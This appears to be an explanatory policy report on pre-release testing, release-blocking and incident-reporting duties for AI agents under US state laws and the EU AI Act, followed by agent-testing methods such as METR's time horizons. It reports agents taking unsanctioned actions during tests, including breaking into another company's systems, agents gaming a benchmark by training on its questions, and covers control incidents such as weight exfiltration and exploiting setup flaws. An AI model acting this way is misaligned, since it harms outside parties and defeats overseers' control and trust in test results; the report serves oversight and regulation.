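# Testing before release, incident reporting and release-blocking criteria for autonomous AI systems

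## What the duties are and who is bound by them

Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted or begun to apply laws on how companies release their most capable AI models. The laws give developers some version of three duties: to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, to withhold or restrict it if the results are bad enough, and to tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong. Legislators wrote these rules for AI models in general, and the rules fit chatbots better than AI agents.

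An AI agent is an AI model joined to software and tools that let it take actions toward a goal with little human supervision. For example, a chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon returns text, while an agent, which could be built on the same model, can open a browser, log in to an airline's site and buy the ticket. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) describes an agent as a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) plus scaffolding, the code that feeds the model information and carries out its commands. None of the laws has a separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the term has no legal definition, and the existing rules for models and for complete AI systems apply to agents too.

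Product rules usually start to matter when a customer gets the product. An agent can do harm well before that, because testing it properly means giving it tools and letting it act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites three accounts from July 2026 of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. One came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. The other two came from developers. In one of those cases, an agent running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models.

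Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within the company, raises a similar problem. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the California statute, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A company that has an agent work on its own code for six months has therefore not deployed it, and does not yet have to publish a report on the model. The statute closes part of this gap by requiring the largest developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The duty to report incidents also applies whether or not the developer has released the model outside the company.

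An agent's actions also affect people who never chose to use it, such as the owner of a server it breaks into. Some harms may not be traceable to any single agent. Gardhouse and Oueslati note in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, acknowledges risks that arise only when agents interact, but does not settle whether the companies that supply the models are responsible for them.

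### How testing, holding back and reporting connect

The first duty is testing, because the release decision depends on it. The American state laws connect the two through a safety framework, a document in which the developer states which dangers it tests for and what it does when a test finds one. The developer chooses its own thresholds, but must describe how it reviews the test results and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, but no state official has to approve a release, so the duty to hold a model back is about as strong as the developer makes it.

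Incident reports are a check on pre-release tests. Suppose an agent fails to break into a well-defended network during a developer's tests, but does so three months after release. Either the test was too weak, or a later change to the tools or the model made the result obsolete. In both cases, the developer has a reason to redo the assessment and perhaps restrict the model. Unless the regulator learns of the break-in, it can rely only on the developer's original test report.

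### The laws as they stand in December 2026

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, on condition that the legislature amend it. The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with what Dougherty (2026) reports is the first American requirement for annual independent audits of AI developers.

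The EU's AI Act, by contrast, covers many kinds of AI, with separate duties for general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. Those duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

| Law | Who it covers | Start date | Regulator | Maximum penalty |
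| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same two tests, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
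| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same two tests | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of such models | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission | The higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

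The maximum penalty for a large company can be much higher in the EU than in California. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the EU maximum as €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. California could fine the same company at most $1 million per violation, though one episode might involve several violations. The European Commission can also order a provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

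The United States has no general federal law imposing these duties. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), but Davis Polk found no federal incident-reporting standard that could substitute for the state rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it, so a future act of Congress could displace much of what the table lists. Until then, the three states may set the national standard by default. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common rule, and Dougherty cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market.

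Binding duties on the companies that build models are rare elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that none outside the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models. Only 22% of the provisions they catalogued are in binding law.

### Who falls inside the line

The state laws classify developers by computing power and revenue. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the total measures how much calculation went into making the model. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with the fuller duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

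The count of training operations includes later training as well as the original run. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model, which is below the threshold, and then 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning to make it a better agent. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. This matters especially for agents, because developers often build agentic skill in the later stages.

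The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the frontier firms above $500 million that the Illinois act covers. OpenAI, for example, meets both tests, so it must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model and report incidents. From 2028, Illinois will also require it to hire an auditor.

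Schwab and colleagues, working from third-party estimates of training compute, placed the French developer Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below the threshold of 10^26 operations as of 30 July 2026. Mistral would therefore owe nothing under the state acts, however much it earned. That could change quickly. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, which may be many months before anyone outside hears of the model.

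A developer with a frontier model and, say, $300 million in revenue falls between these two cases. It must publish a basic report on each model and report critical safety incidents within the legal deadline. But the penalty clauses of all three acts apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law without facing a fine under these acts.

The EU's test leaves more room for judgment. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, but the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. It says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta has not, though signing is voluntary and the underlying duties apply either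 way.

### What the tests leave out

Most companies that build agents do not train large models but rent access to someone else's and write the scaffolding. Suppose a ten-person firm builds a bookkeeping agent on a rented frontier model, and the agent empties a client's account. The state laws do not apply to the firm because it has not trained a model. The client is a deployer (someone who puts the agent to work) and does not have to report the incident either. The laws do cover the model's developer, but it can report only what it learns of, and a loss of this size would fall far below their definition of a reportable incident. Anyone may file a report with the state, including the firm, but the same definition would apply.

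The state laws do not exempt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer that releases the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has deployed it and owes the usual duties, but can then see little of what people do with the copies. A firm that lightly retrains such a model is probably not covered, because California's definition depends on the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". The laws do not cover open models below the 10^26 threshold. Even a covered developer need not report an incident involving one of its smaller models, though California and Illinois encourage it to.

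The EU leaves less of this uncovered. Its rules for AI systems can reach the company that builds an agent as well as the one that trained the model. Transparency rules for agents that deal with people have applied since August 2026. The heavier duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. That postponement does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

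### Should the line be wider?

California's legislators deliberately kept the law narrow. They wrote in their findings that they wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and they accepted that smaller developers' models might need a law later. Compute and revenue are also more practical tests than autonomy. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute and revenue do fairly well on the first two, since a company plans its training budget and knows its income, although outsiders usually have to estimate the compute. Autonomy does much worse because there is no agreed scale for it, and an agent's autonomy can change when a customer connects a new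 tool.

Regulators are also few. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people at the EU's AI Office work on enforcement, and argued that they should concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models. Advocates of regulating models instead of uses argue that this puts the burden on developers and leaves everyone else free to use the technology as they see fit, according to a paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

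However, a separate review of state bills by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) records the objection that compute thresholds miss smaller models that reach worrying abilities through more efficient training. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a compute threshold cannot account for agents at all, and that better criteria would be an agent's autonomy, the setting in which it runs and the tools it can use. In their most worrying example, University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, there might be no frontier developer with a duty to report it. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy models.

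Matias and Zhang say New York's law includes regular audits and guidance on when a developer should not deploy a model, but the amended act contains neither. This error does not affect their main objection, because the amendment kept the 10^26 threshold.

I̶t̶ ̶s̶e̶e̶m̶s̶

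## What must be done and published before release

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering all their frontier models, a report on each new model, and regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York and Illinois copied these requirements and added to them. The EU's Code of Practice requires more. Companies that follow it must assess a model in set steps and tell the AI Office why they judged the risk acceptable.

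Most of the requirements that apply before release are about disclosure. Only the EU's law directly requires a developer to test its models, and no law or bill discussed here requires a test designed for agents.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. The most important for a release are how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, and how it uses outside assessors. The topic closest to autonomous agents is the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight.

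The framework only has to cover "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The framework therefore doesn't have to cover the risk that an agent wipes a customer's database.

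The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The text therefore seems to let a company loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the change a few weeks later. The statute's ban on materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework might cover the worst cases.

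Every frontier developer must publish the transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, and give the public a way to contact the developer. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and anything else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, which most leading developers already publish with new models. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. Because the report can come out at the same time as the model, outsiders may have no chance to read it and object before the release.

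Developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, by default every quarter. These summaries are confidential. The statute doesn't say that developers must carry out a new assessment each quarter, so how much the state learns depends on what each developer has committed to in its framework.

### What New York changed

California and New York have nearly the same requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster describes them as identical, but the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, where California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York's wording could help a regulator argue that a framework is too vague. New York's regulator must also agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than the quarterly one, whereas in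 California the developer can choose a different schedule alone.

New York's main addition is the disclosure statement. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, its main address and New York offices, its major owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model changes, and must pay a share of the regulator's costs. These requirements give the regulator a list of companies to monitor and people to contact, but they don't address the safety of a model.

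The regulator can also write rules, including further reporting and publication requirements. For example, it could require developers to send it their frameworks directly. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that California's agency has no similar power.

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed more than they added. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 banned developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) reported. The amendments removed that ban, along with the "safety and security protocol", which had to detail the developer's testing procedures. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls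 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This was a fair criticism of a ban on "unreasonable" risk, but the amendments removed the standard instead of making it more specific.

Cooley also says that the amendment dropped a mandatory annual audit and a section protecting employees who report dangers. An early New York State Senate print of the bill contains both, and also requires records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the developer's tests. Another print, archived as the New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, has no employee section, so the legislature may have cut some of these provisions before the governor signed the bill.

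### Audits in Illinois and in Congress

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an outside audit, which New York does not. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and its report covers any material departures from the rules and the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

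A compliance audit checks whether a company did what its framework promised. Suppose the framework promises that experts will spend 50 hours trying to get each new model to carry out a cyberattack. The auditor would check whether they spent the 50 hours, but would not have to decide whether 50 hours was enough. The audit could catch a company that skips its tests under pressure to release, but would do little about one whose tests were always too easy.

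Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, and has its own disclosure statement, which must be renewed every year. The statement and the whistleblower protections apply from January 2027, a year before the framework and audit requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act gives no separate start date for transparency reports, so they seem to be due from 2027 too.

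A bill in Congress would have outsiders judge the adequacy of a framework as well as compliance with it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, has two levels of outside checking:

- A "large" developer would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. This covers companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.
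- A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, for internal use as well as for release.

The verifier would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate the wording first. Under the bill, the verifier would judge safeguards adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a coding agent's benefits outweigh a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous cyberattack, and the bill has no method for settling that disagreement.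 The department would have to write minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, which might narrow it.

The bill would also displace the state acts' rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

### Voluntary access for the US government

The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the order as a turn toward oversight of the most powerful models, at least on national security. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but argues that the result is a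 licensing system in practice.

The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could take part in the scheme and still give officials very little time. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government was withholding details of the scheme. Outsiders therefore can't check what officials test for or what happens if they find a problem.

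### The EU's steps from risk to release

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets out a procedure for the release decision as well as the documents. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes roughly the following sequence for a model that its developer plans to sell as an agent.

1. The developer identifies the risks the model could pose. The Code names some that every signatory must consider, including cyberattacks and loss of control.
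2. It analyses each risk. It gathers information from outside the model, such as records of past incidents, and works out how the harm could come about. An agent might, say, find a password on a web page and use it to enter another company's system. The developer runs evaluations to see whether the model can do this, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the result with acceptance criteria that it has already written down, and decides whether to continue development, release the model or use it.
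4. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards. It might block the agent from using passwords that its user did not supply. It then has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead.

The developer records all this in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the EU market. The report has to describe the model, the assessment and the safeguards, and give the developer's reasons for proceeding. The requirement to give reasons is the most useful difference from California's rules, because it lets readers challenge the developer's argument. In California, a large developer must summarise its assessments and their results but doesn't have to explain why they justify the release.

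The developer still writes its own acceptance criteria, so a signatory with a high tolerance for risk can follow every step and release a dangerous model. The AI Office can question the criteria, but only after reading a report that may arrive on release day.

Companies do not need a wholly separate framework for each jurisdiction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a combined draft, *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU's rules for models they released before 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

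### Disclosing a test and running one

California's law requires developers to describe how they assess models and to follow that description, but it doesn't specify any tests they must run. Suppose one company promises in its framework to test every new model's hacking ability for two weeks, while another promises that senior staff will "consider relevant evidence". If both skip the hacking test, only the first has broken the law. More precise commitments give a company more ways to violate its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague language.

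The case for this approach is that tests go out of date quickly. If a legislature had prescribed a particular hacking benchmark in 2024, developers would probably have had to keep running it long after every leading model could pass. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say SB 53 relies on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to check their claims. They say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. The checking is the weaker part for now, because California requires no audit and its regulator can't write detailed rules.

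Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. A provider that ran no evaluations would breach the EU's law, but could comply with California's if its framework promised none and it honestly reported that it had run none.

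Even the EU lets providers choose their tests, and its Code has no separate test for agents. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to models, not AI systems, so it doesn't directly cover the finished agent with its tools and permissions. Signatories must still use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. A provider that tested a model only as a chatbot and then sold it as an agent would have trouble defending its testing, but the AI Office would have to argue this case by case.

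### What a duty for agents could require

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to define checkpoints at which a human must approve its actions. Staes-Polet's 2025 analysis of the EU rules groups the measures into risk assessment, transparency tools, technical controls and human oversight. A legislator could turn these ideas into three fairly concrete duties.

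The simplest requirement would be for the developer to publish the configuration it tested: which tools the agent had, which accounts it could use, whether it could reach the open internet, and what it could do without asking. A customer who planned to give the agent access to a payroll system could then see whether the developer had tested it with one. The developer can't foresee every tool that customers will connect, which is a good reason not to make it test them all, but it does know what it tested. This seems the best requirement to start with, because it takes little work and would make existing reports much more informative.

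Human approval is harder to regulate. A rule could require an agent to get its user's approval before it spends money, deletes data or changes its own permissions. But if the agent asks 200 times a day and each request takes 20 seconds to read properly, the user needs over an hour a day to read them all, and will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. A useful rule would therefore also require evidence that users catch harmful requests. The developer could insert some into a trial and report how many the users rejected.

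The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems set a precedent by requiring automatic logs and, in most cases, at least six months' storage. An agent's log would need to record each action, the time, the account used, the result and any human approval. Without these records, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent acted on an instruction or on its own. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since a full log of an office agent's work contains much of the office's correspondence. A law could leave the logs with the customer and give investigators access only after an incident.

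These duties would fall partly on the firms that build and deploy agents, most of which the state laws do not cover. A legislature could keep the present scope and still require frontier developers to disclose the configuration they tested and offer customers approval and logging features.

### One release in three jurisdictions

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to release an agent on 1 March 2027. The agent can browse the web and run code, and uses a new model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The company already offers other frontier models in New York and has signed the EU Code. It learned on 1 September 2026 that the new model would exceed the EU's compute threshold, and its staff started using the model in October. The company reports on internal use at the end of each quarter.

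| Date | Document | Where it goes | Required by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 15 September 2026 | Notice that the model will meet the EU's test for systemic risk | European Commission | EU AI Act |
| 31 December 2026 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | California |
| By 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement, with payment | New office in the Department of Financial Services | New York |
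| In place before 1 March 2027 | Safety framework, reviewed within the past year | Company website; AI Office for the EU version | California, New York, EU Code |
| By 1 March 2027 | Transparency report, which can be a system card | Company website | California, New York |
| By 1 March 2027 | Safety and Security Model Report | AI Office | EU Code |
| By 1 March 2027 | Technical documentation | Company files, for the AI Office on request | EU AI Act |
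| By 1 March 2027 | Summary of the training data | Published | EU AI Act |
| 31 March 2027 | Next summary on internal use | Both state regulators | California, New York |

If the company also joined the federal scheme, it would give the government access on or after 30 January 2027.

Suppose that on 1 June the company lets the agent make payments from a user's bank account, without retraining the model. The agent is now much more dangerous, but California and New York require a new transparency report only for a new or "substantially modified" model, and the company's own framework defines what counts as substantial. The company could reasonably say that the model hasn't changed. Under the EU Code, it would have to update its model report if the payment tool materially undermined its reasons for judging the risk acceptable. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering the change directly, because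 its definition of a substantial modification includes adding a new feature significant enough to need a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk.

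## How to test an agent for a release decision, and who should do it

The laws leave the choice of tests to developers, so the methods come mostly from the companies' own safety teams and a few outside groups. It makes sense to test first whether an agent could cause a particular harm if it tried, then how often it does harmful things that nobody asked for, and then whether the safeguards would stop it. The first test can make the others unnecessary for that harm. If an agent can't break into a company's network even with good tools and plenty of time, the developer doesn't yet need a safeguard against that.

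### Choosing the outcome and the tasks

A test plan should start by describing the feared outcome precisely enough that an observer could tell whether it had happened. For example, "Working alone from an ordinary employee's account, the agent takes control of a mid-sized company's servers within a week" specifies the target, the starting point, the amount of help and the time limit, whereas "cyber misuse" is too vague. The browsing and coding agent in the previous section's example would need two versions of this plan, one in which a criminal gives the orders and one in which the agent acts on its own initiative.

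Testers can't attack a real company, so they build tasks that simulate an attack. Some tasks cover a single step, such as finding a weakness in a program. Others run the whole attack against a replica network. These take longer to build, but testers learn more from them, because an agent that can do every step may still lose track of the task over a week of work. If experts can't say whether a score should change the release decision, the tasks were probably the wrong ones. Testers can guard against this by writing down beforehand what score would worry them.

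Tests also become "saturated" as agents improve. Once the best agents pass nearly every task, a test can't distinguish a fairly dangerous agent from a very dangerous one. A score can also be too high because the agent cheated. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark describes a benchmark in which agents had to train other models, and some agents trained them on the benchmark's own questions. Testers have to check how an agent got its result before they count it as a success.

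### Preparing a place to test

An agent with hacking tools can damage outside systems during the test itself, as happened in 2026. That October, the US standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The guidance aims to prevent and contain control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the limits its operator set. Two of its ten practices concern preparation.

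The first is to build technical controls:

- Operators should give the agent only the access its task requires, run it on single-use machines where possible, and limit communication between agents to intended channels.
- The agent should reach the network through a monitored gateway, ideally with a short list of permitted addresses. Operators should pay special attention to any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved.
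- Operators should decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, automate those responses where they can, and have a fast way to shut the agent down.
- They should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup often, and should have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. They should use AI attackers only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems.

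The second practice is to prepare the staff. They should agree on how to recognise incidents and near-misses and how to score their severity, rehearse the response, give affected outsiders a way to report, and work with independent evaluators.

Some of these controls make a test less informative. An agent without internet access may fail at a task it could do with a search engine, and a nearly empty network is easy to recognise as a fake. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise giving agents clear instructions about what is out of bounds. This is good practice, but not every customer will do it. One compromise is to keep the strict network limits, build a convincing replica inside them, and repeat some trials with the vague instructions a hurried customer would write.

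### Bringing out the agent's full ability

After release, thousands of users will look for ways to get more out of an agent. Testers have to find these ways first, so they put effort into elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability through better tools, prompts or training, or through more attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one way to test an agent. The testers first use a small development set of tasks to choose the scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the agent on a separate, larger test set, so that it isn't tuned to the tasks it is scored on. The agent attempts each task six times. Afterwards, the testers check whether it had a large enough budget of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and several people review any runs in which it may have cheated.

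Testers can usually spot weak elicitation in the transcripts. The agent may run out of budget halfway through a task or repeatedly get the format of a command wrong. If doubling the budget raises its success rate from 20% to 35%, testers haven't yet measured the most it can do. Refusals can also hide what a model is capable of. A model that refuses to hack a server may still be able to do it, and some user may find a way around the refusal. Testers therefore need a version of the model without refusal training, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed.

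In theory, METR's roughly 1,000 runs take about a day, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and human review typically stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. A tester who gets the model five days before release will have to skip something, and elicitation is easy to skip. A test report should therefore include when the testers got access and how much computing they used.

### How the time horizon works

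METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability. It measures difficulty, not how long the agent can run. For most tasks, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. A simple version is

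$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + t/h}$$

where *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the 50% horizon.

If *h* is 8 hours, the agent succeeds on 1/(1 + 1/8), or 89%, of one-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and a quarter of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 2 hours, because 1/(1 + *t*/8) equals 0.8 when *t* is 2. Its 99% horizon is about five minutes. METR's real curves can be steeper or flatter than this one, so the 80% horizon isn't always a quarter of the 50% horizon.

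A customer who wants reliable work should look at the 80% figure. Someone assessing misuse should care about much lower success rates, because an attacker may not mind failing three times out of four. Ten independent attempts at that 24-hour task would have a 94% chance of at least one success, but real attempts are not independent. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so more attempts help mainly with the mixed group.

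Time horizons have grown quickly. METR measured a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), assesses newer public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account of the results, which says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow about tenfold in the year that California lets a large developer wait before reviewing its safety framework.

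The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the test was nearly saturated. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. When METR fixed a modelling mistake in March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help at the top of the range, but someone still has to estimate how long people would need for them.

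*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a plausible systematic error in those human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours might really be 17 or 92. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get barely any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

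Real work is also messier than these tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times the figure from OpenAI's own data on internal work and 41 times the figure from Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

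This is only partly reassuring. Hacking is probably more like the benchmark than office work, because breaking into a server has a clear goal and the agent can check at each step whether it has worked. A months-long fraud, which involves persuading people and revising plans, may be closer to messy tasks.

### Can a model invent a training method?

Developers also test whether a model could do AI research well enough to speed up the creation of its successors. Pass-or-fail tasks suit research poorly because the aim is usually to improve on an existing result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that measures how much of a human invention's benefit a model can match.

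Epoch asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to each develop a new training method that beat a strong existing one, from the first idea to the final analysis. It gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip) and blocked internet access. Epoch then compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its mistakes. SDPO was introduced in a recent paper that neither model had seen.

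On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from tricks outside the task's scope. Without those tricks, and at similar training times, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

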